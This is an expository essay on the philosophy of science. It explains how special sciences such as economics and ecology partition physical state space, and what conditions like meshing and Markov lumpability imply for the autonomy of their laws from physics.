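# How the special sciences divide the space of physical states, and what this implies for their autonomy from physics

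## Physics, the special sciences and the space of physical states

The special sciences are all the sciences other than fundamental physics: chemistry, biology, psychology, economics and others, including branches of physics such as thermodynamics that do not deal with the ultimate constituents of matter. Everything they study consists of physical parts, and as far as anyone can tell those parts move as physical laws require. Yet biologists and economists find regularities that they state in terms absent from fundamental physics, such as fitness and money. How these two facts fit together is a standing problem in the philosophy of science. In 1997 the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked, "So then, why is there anything except physics?", and admitted that he did not even know how to think about an answer. In *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, Loewer (2009) takes Fodor to be asking how other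 sciences can have autonomous laws if physics is fundamental and complete in its domain.

Fodor's favourite case is Gresham's law in economics. When two kinds of money circulate at the same face value but one has a higher intrinsic value, such as gold coins alongside paper notes, people hoard the better money and pay with the worse until the better money has left circulation. Loewer gives the example of Germany in the 1920s, where people hoarded gold once large quantities of paper money had entered the economy. Loewer (2011), in *The emergence of time's arrows and special science laws from physics*, quotes a fuller version of the law, which adds that a government must compulsorily overvalue one money and undervalue the other. This condition matters because without a fixed rate, sellers could ask for more of the bad money.

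Neither version specifies what money consists of. Fodor (1974) pointed out in *Special Sciences* that some monetary exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads that served as currency in North America), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. Some now involve electronic balances. A coin that changes hands and a change of charge in a bank's memory chips share very little that a physicist would single out, but an economist counts both as payments. Fodor did not insist that Gresham's law is true, and thought that any true generalisation of a future economics would serve his purpose just as well. He also did not take the law to be exceptionless. Like most laws of the special sciences, it holds *ceteris paribus* (other things being equal).

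### The states of a gas

To compare an economist's description of the world with a physicist's, it helps to have a picture of all the physical states that a system could be in. The usual starting point is a gas of N particles in a box. In classical mechanics, three position coordinates and three momentum coordinates give the complete state of one particle (momentum is mass times velocity). The whole gas therefore needs 3N positions and 3N momenta:

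x = (q₁, …, q₃ₙ, p₁, …, p₃ₙ), with n = N.

A microstate is a complete physical description of a system at one time. For a gas of N simple particles, it lists the three position coordinates and three momentum components of each particle. The set X of all the microstates the gas could have is its phase space, which has 6N dimensions, and each microstate is one point in it. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so even if each molecule were a simple particle, specifying one point would take about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers. The phase space of a bead on a straight wire is easier to draw. It is a plane, because the bead has only one position and one momentum.

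As the particles move, the point traces a path called a trajectory. Physicists write φₜ(x) for the microstate that x evolves into after a time t. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) calls the evolution deterministic when every microstate has exactly one past and one future. Trajectories then never cross, since a microstate at a crossing would have two pasts or two futures.

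The remaining ingredient is a measure μ, which assigns sizes to regions of phase space. If one ignores the forces between molecules, the region in which all N molecules sit in the left half of the box takes up a fraction 1/2ᴺ of the phase space open to the gas, because each molecule has half the volume available to it. For 100 molecules, the fraction is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Treating these sizes as probabilities requires a further assumption about how likely the system is to be in one region rather than another.

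Nobody who reads a pressure gauge learns the microstate. If two molecules of the same kind swap positions and momenta, the microstate changes while the pressure stays as it was. One can therefore collect all the microstates that go with the same large-scale description M into one region:

X_M = {x in X such that M(x) = M}.

Because description and region correspond one to one, "macrostate" can refer to either. Every microstate has exactly one macrostate, so the regions form a partition of the space, meaning that they cover all of it without overlapping.

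The same construction applies beyond gases. In *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation*, Sticker (2026) describes the concepts of many sciences as groups of underlying states whose remaining differences scientists ignore: temperature groups molecular configurations by mean kinetic energy, and money groups physically different objects by their use as a medium of exchange. The phase space of an isolated system large enough to contain a whole economy has a region where bad money has just entered circulation and another where good money is hoarded. Gresham's law then becomes the claim that, other things being equal, trajectories that pass through the first region go on to the second.

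No one could write these regions down, and their points must sometimes represent more than the object being classified. A perfect forgery may match a genuine banknote molecule for molecule, so whether a note is money also depends on the issuing bank, the law and the note's history. A point in the phase space of the whole system includes the state of the bank and the courts, and if the laws are deterministic in the sense above, it also fixes the note's past.

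Standard quantum mechanics represents states in a different space, called Hilbert space, because it does not assign a particle an exact position and momentum at the same time. Philosophers have nonetheless debated microstates and macrostates mostly in classical terms.

### Relations between the sciences

Four terms recur in arguments about how such descriptions relate to physics. One is supervenience. Higher-level facts supervene on physical facts if the higher-level facts cannot differ unless the physical facts differ too. For example, the pressure of a gas cannot change while the position and momentum of every molecule stay the same. The dependence is one-way, because many microstates have the same pressure.

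A realiser is a physical state or property that makes a higher-level property present in a given case. A property is multiply realisable if it can have physically different realisers. Being locked, for example, has one realiser in a padlock with a key and another in a combination lock (Butterfield 2011, *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*). Fitness is an extreme case, because what makes a cockroach fit is very different from what makes a daffodil fit. Butterfield adds that fitness, unlike being locked, has a substantial theory attached to it, the theory of natural selection, so multiple realisability alone does not give a property a place in a science.

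A theory reduces to another when its laws can be derived from the other's with the help of definitions or bridge principles, which are statements that link the terms of the two theories. Fodor attacks a version in which reducing the special-science law "S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations" takes two steps. The first is to find physical predicates P₁ and P₂ such that, as a matter of law, something is S₁ exactly when it is P₁, and S₂ exactly when it is P₂. The second is to show that "P₁ situations bring about P₂ situations" is a law of physics. Butterfield's notion of reduction is more permissive because he accepts definitions that join many unlike physical cases with the word "or". Two philosophers can therefore agree about all the science and still disagree about whether a law reduces.

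A predicate or generalisation is projectible if its observed instances support predictions about new cases. For example, after seeing many green plants make carbohydrates in sunlight, we can expect the next one to do so too. Fodor's example of a predicate that is not projectible is "is transported to a distance of less than three miles from the Eiffel Tower". It is true of many things and marks out a region of phase space as well as any other predicate does, but no science has a law about those things. So showing that monetary exchanges form a region of phase space is not enough to show that economics has laws.

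### Three claims in tension

With these terms in place, Fodor's puzzle can take the form of three claims, which Loewer lists as follows:

1. Physical entities constitute or realise everything that belongs to the subject matter of the special sciences.
2. The laws of microphysics are complete in their domain. The physical state of an isolated system and the laws together fix its later states or, if the laws are indeterministic, the chances of those states.
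3. Some special sciences have kinds, laws and explanations that do not reduce to those of physics.

Fodor accepted all of them. Jaegwon Kim, his most persistent critic, accepted physical constitution and the completeness of physics but denied that the special sciences have irreducible laws.

An example shows the tension. When bad money enters an economy and the gold later disappears, one microstate realises the first event and a later microstate realises the second. If physics is complete and deterministic, the earlier microstate leads to the later one by physical law, and the same holds for every other episode of this kind. The regularity therefore looks very much as if it reduces to physics, since physical facts and laws make it true wherever it is true, and it is hard to see what else could make it a law.

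However, there are few actual reductions. Loewer counts the laws of chemical combination and thermodynamics as the best cases, and writes that no one has any idea how physics makes true the Hardy–Weinberg law, which gives the frequencies of genotypes in a population that mates at random. This is not his strongest example, since the formula follows by simple probability from assumptions about mating and inheritance. A physical explanation would have to show why real populations come close to meeting those assumptions. Gresham's law lacks even this partial derivation.

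The three claims contradict one another only with the further premise that whatever physical facts and laws make true must also be derivable from physics in the way that reduction requires. Fodor rejected this premise, arguing that the many physical forms of money do not make up any single kind that physicists recognise.

Others would give up completeness instead. Some emergentists hold that special-science laws sometimes override physical laws, or fill gaps that physical laws leave open. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued more cautiously that the evidence for fundamental laws comes from very simple systems in very special conditions, and so does not show that the laws cover everything. Loewer replies that anyone who showed that the laws for microscopic systems fail in macroscopic ones would win a Nobel Prize. This reply counts against the view that living things or markets make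 particles violate physical laws, but it does not supply the evidence that Cartwright says is missing.

It is also unclear which physics the claims refer to. Current theories can hardly be complete, because physicists have not yet united quantum mechanics with general relativity, and nobody knows what a final theory would contain. This difficulty is called Hempel's dilemma, after the philosopher Carl Hempel. One response, in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025), is to claim only that current special sciences supervene on current physics. A future computer science might distinguish regions of space-time that contain a quantum-gravitational computer from regions that do not. That science would not supervene on today's physics, but it would plausibly supervene on the physics of its own time. The gap in current physics hardly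 matters for coins and banks because, as Loewer notes, the unsolved problem concerns black holes and the Big Bang, which are far from anything economists study.

### Three senses of autonomy

Whether the three claims are compatible depends on what it means for a special science to be autonomous. "Autonomy" has at least three senses, and an argument for autonomy in one sense does not by itself establish it in the others.

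Methodological autonomy is independence in the conduct of research. Psychologists can study implicit bias without a theory of quantum gravity, and ecologists can study wildebeest migration without learning particle physics, even though the Schrödinger equation (the basic law of motion in quantum mechanics) in principle describes the herd, as Robertson (2021) remarks in *Autonomy generalised*. The independence has limits, since doctors detect disease with magnetic resonance scanners, which depend on nuclear physics. Hardly anyone denies that the special sciences are autonomous in this sense, and it is compatible with the completeness of physics. This autonomy might exist only because the equations of physics are difficult to solve.

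Explanatory autonomy is the stronger claim that some higher-level explanations are better than any physical account of the same events. Loewer reports an example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In the early eighteenth century John Arbuthnot examined 82 years of London birth records and found that boys outnumbered girls in every year. Tracing the physics and chemistry of each conception could in principle give the right totals, but the unbroken run would still look like a gigantic coincidence. With R. A. Fisher's explanation, it no longer does. Parents who tend to have offspring of the scarcer sex have more grandchildren on average, so natural selection pushes the sex ratio back towards a balance. Because more boys than girls died young, that balance included a surplus of boys at birth.

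Philosophers disagree about what makes such an explanation better. Some defenders of explanatory autonomy trace it to human cognitive limits alone. *Abstraction and Explanatory Relevance* (2011) argues against that concession, claiming that some higher-level explanations are more relevant to what they explain. Zhang (2026), in *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences*, proposes a test that does not mention human limits: a lower-level account makes a higher-level one redundant only if it can replace the higher-level account without loss. If economists explain a narrower spread of wages by a higher minimum wage, a record of why each worker earns their wage could not replace that explanation, because it leaves open how the spread would have differed under another minimum. A physical model that preserved this relation between the minimum and the spread would pass the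 test. Explanatory autonomy in Zhang's sense can therefore fail in a particular case, and only examining the rival account can show whether it does. Such autonomy is also compatible with a physical explanation of why the higher-level pattern holds. Franklin (2022), in *Explaining the Autonomy of the Special Sciences*, defends that combination for nerve signals, which are autonomous from the motions of individual ions across the nerve cell's membrane.

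Metaphysical autonomy means that physical facts and laws do not fix which special-science laws there are. For example, economics would be metaphysically autonomous if two worlds could match in every physical fact and law, yet Gresham's law were a genuine law in one and a mere regularity in the other. Bad money would drive out good on exactly the same occasions in both. Loewer attributes this view to Fodor and rejects it, because a law that makes no difference to what happens seems superfluous. Robertson describes a more extreme form, in which the physical facts do not even fix which animals and economies a world contains. Supervenience rules out that form. It rules out the Gresham's law example only if facts about which regularities are laws also supervene on physics, which Fodor and Loewer disagree about.

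## How a science divides the space of physical states

A special science ignores most of the differences between microstates. If one air molecule in a bank vault speeds up slightly, the microstate changes but no economic fact does, so the two microstates are alike as far as economics goes. Write x ~ y when microstates x and y are alike in this way for some given science. The relation divides phase space into regions if it has three properties. Every microstate must be like itself, y must be like x whenever x is like y, and x must be like z whenever x is like y and y is like z. Mathematicians call the last property transitivity, and a relation with all three an equivalence relation. The cell that contains x is then

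[x] = {y in X such that y ~ x}.

Two cells that share a microstate must be the same cell, because every microstate in either cell is like the shared one. The cells therefore form a partition. One can also start from a partition and call two microstates alike when they lie in the same cell. Partitions and equivalence relations can therefore each be defined in terms of the other, as Plebani and Spolaore note in *Subject Matter* (2020).

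The map σ (sigma) takes each microstate to its cell: σ(x) = [x]. Because each microstate has exactly one cell, macrostates supervene on microstates. In *Levels*, List (2019) calls such a map a supervenience mapping and adds the condition that every higher-level state has at least one lower-level state that realises it. If several lower-level states realise the same higher-level state, List calls this multiple realisability. This is weaker than what Fodor had in mind, because two microstates in one cell may differ only in the speed of a molecule, whereas wampum and cheques are physically very different.

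One can also use the map in reverse, to go from a claim to the set of all microstates that would make it true. A claim such as "prices are rising" is true in many different macrostates, and its set of microstates is the union of their cells.

### An example with twelve states

Suppose a system has twelve microstates, numbered 0 to 11. One science classifies them only as even or odd, a second only by the remainder when each one's number is divided by 3, and a third only as low (0–5) or high (6–11).

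One partition refines another if each of its cells lies wholly inside a cell of the other. Grouping the states by their remainder on division by 6 refines the even/odd partition, because the remainder determines whether the number is even or odd. The finest partition puts each state in its own cell, and the coarsest puts all twelve in one.

Even/odd and remainder by 3 do not stand in this relation in either direction. The cell {0, 3, 6, 9} contains both even and odd numbers, and the even numbers include all three remainders. Philosophers say that two such partitions cross-classify the states. Their joint refinement counts two states as alike only if both sciences do, and has these six cells:

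| | Remainder 0 | Remainder 1 | Remainder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0, 6 | 4, 10 | 2, 8 |
| Odd | 3, 9 | 1, 7 | 5, 11 |

The two members of each cell differ by 6, so one is low and the other is high. Adding the third science's description therefore identifies the microstate exactly, although each of the three descriptions alone leaves four or six candidates. One coarse description can thus supply information that another lacks, even if neither is more fundamental.

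In the table every row meets every column, so learning that a number is even rules out none of the remainders. Plebani and Spolaore call partitions of this kind orthogonal, giving the number of dodos and the number of goats as an example. Partitions can also cross-classify without being orthogonal. If a fourth science divides the states into 0–3, 4–7 and 8–11, its partition cross-classifies with the low/high partition because 4–7 includes both low and high states. But every state in 0–3 is low. The partitions of actual sciences probably overlap in this partial way more often than they are orthogonal.

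A partition need not group states in a way that is simple to describe. Twelve states can be partitioned in 4,213,597 ways, of which 2,047 have exactly two cells. Even/odd and low/high are two of those 2,047, but most of the others have no short description. A real phase space has infinitely many points and infinitely many partitions. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, call levels of description "cheap" because any choice of which details to leave out produces one, however contrived. For example, dropping a decimal place from every measurement gives a new level but teaches us nothing. They argue that a level of explanation should also have its own class of explanatory questions.

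Admitting only regions that correspond to physical properties would not help either. Hoefer and Smeenk write in *Philosophy of the Physical Sciences* that in classical mechanics, essentially any function from phase space to the real numbers counts as a physical property. Whether anyone can define a given region in the language of physics is a separate question.

### Levels and subject matters

List uses partitions as the simplest case of a general theory of levels. A system of levels consists of levels and supervenience mappings between them, subject to three conditions. First, mappings combine, so if chemistry supervenes on physics and biology supervenes on chemistry, the system also contains a mapping from physics straight to biology. Second, each level has a mapping to itself, which changes nothing. Third, there is at most one mapping from any level to any other. Partitions of a single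 set meet these conditions if each partition has a mapping to every partition it refines. A higher level is then a coarser partition.

Treating levels as partitions differs from the older idea that levels sort things by size. In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam arranged the sciences in a single column by what they study, with elementary particles at the bottom, followed by atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular organisms and social groups. Each thing above the bottom had to consist of things from the level below. List repeats Kim's objection that a slab of marble is bigger than its pieces but is not in any useful sense a higher-level thing. A computer is also hard to place in the column, because it has both physical and computational properties. If levels are partitions, the computer does not need a single place, since one partition can group its states by voltage and another by the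 program it is running.

Partitions also need not form a single sequence from finer to coarser. List's example is biology and geology, both of which presumably supervene on physics. If the mineral in a deep vein of rock were replaced with another while every organism stayed the same, the geological facts would change but the biological facts would not, so geology does not supervene on biology. Biology does not supervene on geology either, because the markings on a species of beetle could change while every rock stayed the same. Both changes require a physical change, so both sciences can supervene on physics even though neither supervenes on the other. Mathematicians call such an ordering partial. List says the same of economics and geology, and Kim expected a complete map of the levels to look like a tree.

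Biology and geology cross-classify the possibilities, but they are not orthogonal, because facts in one can rule out possibilities in the other. If geologists count a rock as chalk only when it formed from the remains of living things, then the presence of chalk rules out a world that never had life.

The philosopher David Lewis (1997), in *Relevant implication*, used the same mathematics to explain what it means for a statement to be about something. He began with subject matters that are parts of the world, such as the 17th century. Two possible worlds are alike with respect to the 17th century if their 17th centuries are exact duplicates. This likeness is an equivalence relation, so it partitions the possible worlds. Some subject matters do not correspond to any part of the world. Lewis's example, which Plebani and Spolaore discuss, is the number of stars. For this subject matter, one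 cell contains the worlds with no stars, the next contains those with exactly one star, and so on. Each cell is a complete answer to the question "How many stars are there?", so one can think of a subject matter as a question.

Lewis says that one subject matter includes another when its partition is at least as fine as the other's. A statement is entirely about a subject matter if it has the same truth value in any two worlds that are alike with respect to that subject matter. "The number of planets is nine" is entirely about the number of planets. In the twelve-state example, "the number is even" is entirely about the remainder on division by 6. But no statement is both entirely about parity and entirely about the remainder on division by 3, apart from those that are true in all twelve states or in none. Two sciences whose partitions are orthogonal therefore have no informative statement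 in common, even though they describe the same system.

A partition records only which distinctions a science draws. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales give the same partition, because any two states that differ in temperature on one scale also differ on the other. Likewise, two sciences with quite different concepts would count as one level if their cells coincided. List avoids this in the more general version of his theory, where each level has its own set of possible worlds. A biological world settles all the biological facts and no others. It picks out the class of physical worlds that would realise it, but it need not be identical with that class, so two distinct levels can pick out the same classes.

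The general theory does not require a lowest level either. Phase space serves as the lowest level in classical mechanics, but List thinks it is an open question whether physicists will ever reach a description that cannot be refined further. If they do not, one can still construct a hypothetical lowest level on which all the others supervene, though it may be only a mathematical device.

### Vague boundaries

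So far every microstate has fallen clearly into one cell. Suppose instead that two samples are alike when a thermometer detects no difference between them, and that it detects only differences of half a degree or more. Samples at 20.0 and 20.4 degrees are then alike, and so are samples at 20.4 and 20.8 degrees, but samples at 20.0 and 20.8 degrees are not. Because this relation is not transitive, it does not partition the states.

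One remedy is to call two samples alike only if the thermometer can distinguish exactly the same samples from each. Samples at 20.0 and 20.4 degrees then differ, because the thermometer can distinguish 20.8 from 20.0 but not from 20.4. This restores transitivity, but on a continuous scale it gives every temperature its own cell, which removes the coarseness the partition was meant to represent. Rounding to the nearest degree keeps the cells coarse, but it separates 20.4 from 20.6, which the thermometer cannot distinguish, and groups 19.6 with 20.4, which it can.

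Many terms in the special sciences have no agreed cut-off. Three trees are not a forest and a hundred thousand growing close together are, but no particular tree makes the difference. Adding a third cell for borderline cases does not help much, since it is just as unclear where the borderline cases begin. A better repair, which philosophers call supervaluation, uses many partitions, each with the line at a different acceptable place, and counts a generalisation as true only if it is true on all of them. The generalisation that forested slopes lose less soil to rain than bare ones should pass this test, because the exact position of the line hardly matters to it. The repair is still an idealisation, since the range of acceptable lines has no sharp limits either. But it is good enough for generalisations that would still hold if the line moved slightly, and any that would not are poor candidates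 for laws.

### States without an economy

The phase space of a system large enough to hold an economy also contains microstates in which the same particles form a hot gas, with no people, banks or coins. A partition has to cover every microstate, but a hot gas has no price level, so the possible values of the price level do not by themselves partition the whole space.

Some worlds have no 17th century, so the subject matter of the 17th century has nothing to pick out in them. Lewis counts any two such worlds as alike. In the same way, all microstates without an economy can go into one leftover cell. If a science has terms only for low even and low odd numbers, it divides the twelve states into {0, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}.

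A quantity with a value of zero is different from one that doesn't apply. A world without stars has zero stars, so it needs no leftover cell when worlds are divided by their number of stars. But a world without money has no inflation rate, so it does belong in a leftover cell. Recording its inflation as zero would group it with economies in which prices are stable.

For an isolated system at a fixed energy, the leftover cell is by far the largest, since very few arrangements of the particles contain anything alive. Keeping this cell is simpler than partitioning only the other microstates, because an economy can collapse, which would take the system outside the space that such a partition covers. Keeping it does no harm as long as nobody expects its microstates to have anything else in common.

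### Money, species and the past

As the perfect forgery showed, being money does not correspond to a region of a banknote's own phase space. Biologists who define species by descent face a similar difficulty. If an animal with the same molecular make-up as a tiger evolved on another planet from unrelated ancestors, it would not be a tiger by that definition. So whether something is money, or a tiger in this sense, depends on facts outside its own microstate.

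Moving to the phase space of the whole society, or of the universe if necessary, includes a banknote's surroundings without losing anything that physics offered. Loewer states the completeness of physics for the universe or for an isolated subsystem. A banknote that people fold, warm and pass around is neither, so its own microstate never determined what would happen to it next.

Properties that depend on the past are harder to assign to a region. If every microstate of the larger system has exactly one past, there is a region for "this note is money", containing the microstates whose trajectories, traced backwards, include the note's production at an authorized mint. But if a past that produced a genuine note and a past that produced a forgery can lead to exactly the same microstate, no region of any phase space will separate the two.

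The solution is to divide histories instead of states. *Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato 2015) defines a history as a function h that gives the system's state h(t) at each time t, and treats the histories that the laws allow as possible worlds. It calls the laws deterministic if no history up to a given time has more than one possible continuation. This condition restricts only the future, so two histories can still reach the same state by different routes. The present state therefore may not determine whether a note is money, even if the laws are deterministic in this sense. Two histories up to t can count as alike when the same things are money at t in both. This is again an equivalence relation, and it partitions a larger set, the set of histories up to t. Lewis's version does not need this change, because a possible world already includes its past.

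However, the repair requires a change to List's account of how levels evolve. List obtains a higher-level history by applying σ to each lower-level state separately:

h′(t) = σ(h(t)).

This is correct for temperature or pressure, which depend only on the state at the time. For money, σ has to act on the whole history up to t. The picture therefore still holds, but the physical realiser of a note's being money is a society together with much of its past, rather than a piece of paper. A physical description of all such realisers would be even less manageable than a list of coins, shells and cheques.

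### State spaces with their own variables

Ecologists often do not start from phase space. In *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, Callender and Cohen (2010) contrast the positions and momenta of physics with the variables in ecological models, such as the numbers of females aged one and aged two. In a model with just these two variables, a population with 40 females aged one and 25 aged two is the point (40, 25) in a plane, which does not appear to be a region of phase space.

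List's distinction between picking out a class and being identical with it removes most of the difficulty. Let σ map each microstate to its correct pair of numbers. The point (40, 25) then picks out the region of all microstates with 40 one-year-old and 25 two-year-old females. Such regions partition the space of microstates, even though ecologists never mention the partition.

Some points in the ecological space pick out nothing, though. Callender and Cohen's main example of an ecological generalisation is Malthus's law of population growth,

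P(t) = P₀eʳᵗ,

where P₀ is the initial population, r the growth rate and t the time. If 100 rabbits grow at a rate of 0.1 per year, the formula gives about 110.5 rabbits after one year. No microstate contains 110.5 living rabbits, so the model breaks List's condition that every higher-level state must have a realiser. Ecologists can read the figure as an approximation, or as an average over many similar populations. In either case only the whole-number points correspond to regions of phase space, and the smooth curve is a convenient summary of jumps between them.

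Phase space has a standard measure of size, and an ecologist may put a different measure on the ecological space. Callender and Cohen see no reason to expect that what is probable under one measure is probable under the other. They compare this to describing the same series of coin flips either by how the coin lands or by whether a woman or a man flips it. A hundred flips by the same woman may give an ordinary mixture of heads and tails, but a measure that made women and men equally likely on each flip, independently of the others, would give a run of a hundred women a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Translating ecological states into regions of phase space therefore does not settle which probabilities an ecologist should use.

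The translation also needs a vocabulary that neither science has on its own. As Callender and Cohen observe, a theory with only ecological terms has no terms for quantum fields, and a theory with only physical terms has none for rabbits. The claim that rabbits supervene on quantum fields therefore requires both sets of terms, as in biochemistry and statistical mechanics. Callender and Cohen see no reason to reject an ecological theory for lacking such bridge principles. The map σ can exist even if nobody can ever write it down.

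## When a division supports laws of its own

A partition records which differences between microstates a science ignores. For such a science to have laws about what happens next, the ignored differences must not affect which macrostate follows. Butterfield states this condition in a simple framework. Let time pass in steps, and let the function T take each microstate s to the microstate T(s) one step later. The map σ takes each microstate to its cell, as before. A partition meshes with the dynamics if all the microstates in any one cell go to the same next cell. There is then a function τ (tau) from cells to cells such that

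σ(T(s)) = τ(σ(s)) for every microstate s.

On the left, the microstate evolves and is then coarse-grained, while on the right it is coarse-grained first and the macro-law τ then gives the next cell. Coarse-graining and time evolution commute when both orders always give the same cell. When they do, anyone who knows τ and the present cell can predict every later cell without knowing the microstate.

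If two microstates in one cell go to different cells, no such τ exists, and the macrostate does not determine what happens next, even though the microstate does. Butterfield's formal definition is slightly stricter, because it also requires the microstates from one cell to fill the next cell completely, which is not necessary for prediction. Suppose that every microstate in which a cup of coffee is hot leads, an hour later, to one in which it is lukewarm. Then "hot, then lukewarm" is a reliable rule, even though the resulting microstates are only some of the lukewarm ones, since coffee can also become lukewarm when someone adds milk.

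### The twelve states in motion

Let the twelve states of the earlier example move in a circle, so that each number gives way to the next and 11 gives way to 0:

T(s) = s + 1 mod 12.

Even states then always become odd and odd states even, so the even/odd partition meshes and its law has a period of 2. The partition by remainder on division by 3 also meshes, and its law takes 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 back to 0, with a period of 3. Because these two partitions are orthogonal, the example shows that two sciences can divide the same states in unrelated ways and both have exact laws, while one complete law governs the underlying states. Both laws follow from T in a line of arithmetic. A scientist who studies only whether the number is even or odd has methodological autonomy, since she never needs to know the number itself, but nothing in the example suggests metaphysical autonomy.

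The low/high division (0–5 and 6–11) does not mesh. States 0 to 4 stay low at the next step and state 5 becomes high, so knowing that a system is low is not enough to predict whether it will be low next. A probabilistic law that gives a low system a 1/6 chance of leaving at each step, however long it has been low, gets the lengths of stays wrong. It is correct for the first step if all the low states are equally likely at the start, because one low state in six leaves. But every complete stay lasts exactly six steps, whereas the law gives that length a probability of about 6.7% and gives stays of more than twelve steps a probability of about 11%. The average stay is six steps in both cases, so a scientist who checked only averages would not notice the error.

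The low/high description has an exact law, "every stay lasts six steps", but using it requires knowing how long the present stay has lasted. An observer who looked only at every sixth step would not need to know this, because low and high would always alternate. So whether a partition meshes depends on the time interval as well as on the cells.

Of the 4,213,597 partitions of the twelve states, only six mesh with a single step. Suppose that one cell contains both s and s + d. Both states move one place on, so s + 1 and s + 1 + d must also share a cell. The same argument applies at each step around the circle, so every state shares a cell with the state d places ahead. The distances between states in the same cell must therefore be the multiples of some divisor of 12. The divisor 1 puts all twelve states in one cell, 12 puts each state in its own cell, and 2, 3, 4 and 6 each group the states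 by their remainder on division by that number. The partitions given by 1 and 12 are trivial. The law for the first is only that the system will be in some state or other, and the law for the second is T itself.

For this T, meshing therefore rules out almost all of the contrived levels that Robertson and Wilson call "cheap". With a different T, it might rule out none. For example, if T left every state unchanged, every partition would mesh, and the law for each would be that nothing changes.

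### Redefining the macrostates

When a partition fails to mesh, one can try changing its cells. Butterfield describes two ways to do this, and the low/high example shows the drawbacks of both.

The first recipe makes the partition coarser. If the states in one cell go to several cells, it joins those cells, and it also joins any of the resulting sets that overlap. Low states go to both low and high, so the recipe joins low with high and leaves one cell containing everything. Butterfield warns that the new cells are liable to be large and uninformative like this. One round is not always enough to make the partition mesh, although he writes that the new partition meshes by construction. For example, if 0 and 6 share a cell and every other state has its own, the first round joins 1 with 7 and the second joins 2 with 8. The partition meshes only after the fifth round, when it groups states by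 their remainder on division by 6.

The second recipe makes the partition finer by splitting each cell according to where its states go next. Low splits into {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and {5}, and high into {6, 7, 8, 9, 10} and {11}. As Butterfield points out, the result need not mesh either. Here state 4 goes to {5} while states 0 to 3 stay in {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, so the recipe has to split that cell again. After five rounds every cell contains a single state.

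No other method would do better for the low/high partition. Of the six partitions that mesh, only the partition into single states refines it, and only the partition that puts every state in one cell is coarser. The choice is therefore between a full microscopic description and one that doesn't distinguish any state from another.

Butterfield suggests that it is easier to start with the dynamics and look for sets of states that the system never leaves. In physics, quantities that stay constant, such as the energy of an isolated system, provide such sets. A partition by energy always meshes, but the resulting law is only that the energy stays the same. Butterfield concedes that all these methods secure determinism "by fiat", and that working scientists usually have more specific reasons for choosing their categories. Such reasons may not exist in every science, and David Papineau has criticised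 Fodor for assuming without argument that special-science categories mesh.

### Laws with probabilities

Physics can sometimes explain a failure to mesh. Butterfield's example is pilot-wave theory, an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions and move deterministically. The microstate consists of these positions and the wave function. If one follows only the wave function, it sometimes jumps unpredictably, but the theory explains the jumps and gives the right probabilities for them. Whether higher-level probabilities are ever objective chances is a separate question.

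Probabilistic laws have their own version of the meshing condition. In a Markov chain, a system moves at random between states, and the probability of each move depends only on the present state, not on how the system reached it. Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, asked when one can lump the states into cells and still have a Markov chain. Write p(s, B) for the total probability of moving from state s into cell B in one step. The chain is lumpable, whatever the starting probabilities, exactly when for every two cells A and B

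p(s, B) = p(s′, B) for all states s and s′ in A.

Deterministic meshing is the special case in which all these probabilities are 0 or 1. The low/high division fails the condition because state 5 moves to high with probability 1 and state 0 with probability 0.

Kemeny and Snell illustrate their theorem with the weather in the Land of Oz, where each day's weather depends only on the day before:

| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
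|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Someone who cares only about good and bad weather can lump rain with snow, since the probability of a nice day after either is 1/4. The lumped chain has its own law, under which bad weather turns good with probability 1/4 and good weather always turns bad. Lumping nice days with snowy ones to predict rain doesn't produce such a law, because rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 and a snowy day with probability 1/4. The probability of rain then depends on earlier days as well as on whether it is raining today. On the first rainless day after rain, nice and snowy weather are equally likely, so the probability of rain the next day is 3/8. On a second rainless day in a row, the probability of nice weather is only 1/5, so the probability of rain the next day falls to 3/10.

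An equation for "rain" and "no rain" alone would contain a quantity from the level below, the share of nice days among the rainless ones. *Stochastic thermodynamics under coarse-graining* (2011) derives the general form of this problem. The transition rates between macrostates depend on how probability is spread over the microstates inside each one, and while that spread is changing, the rates generally change too. Lumpability removes this dependence. *Quantum Coarse-Graining, Symmetries and Reducibility of Dynamics* (2018) states the corresponding condition for continuous-time chains, which ensures that transitions between macrostates have definite rates.

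A model of a gas satisfies the condition exactly. Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest imagined N numbered balls divided between two urns, like molecules in two connected containers. At each step, someone picks a ball at random and moves it to the other urn. A microstate specifies which urn each ball is in, so 100 balls have about 1.27 × 10³⁰ microstates. The macrostate is the number n of balls in the left urn, which has only 101 possible values. If n is 70, it falls to 69 with probability 0.7 and rises to 71 with probability 0.3, whichever 70 balls are in the urn. The microscopic chain is therefore lumpable, and *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) derives the macroscopic Ehrenfest chain from it in this way. On average, the surplus over 50 shrinks from 20 to 19.6 in one step, much as a difference in pressure between two containers dies away. However, the model assumes that the moves are random,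 whereas classical mechanics is deterministic.

A macro-law can also depend on how the system begins, so the same cells and dynamics may support a law from one starting distribution but not from another. In strong lumping, which Kemeny and Snell characterised, the lumped process is a Markov chain from any starting distribution. Weak lumping requires this only for some starting distributions. *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* (2026) also identifies exact lumping, in which the lumped process is a Markov chain if the microstates in each cell start with the right relative probabilities. According to the paper, nearly all the weak lumpings that probability theorists have studied are strong or exact, and the exact ones tend to be the surprising ones.

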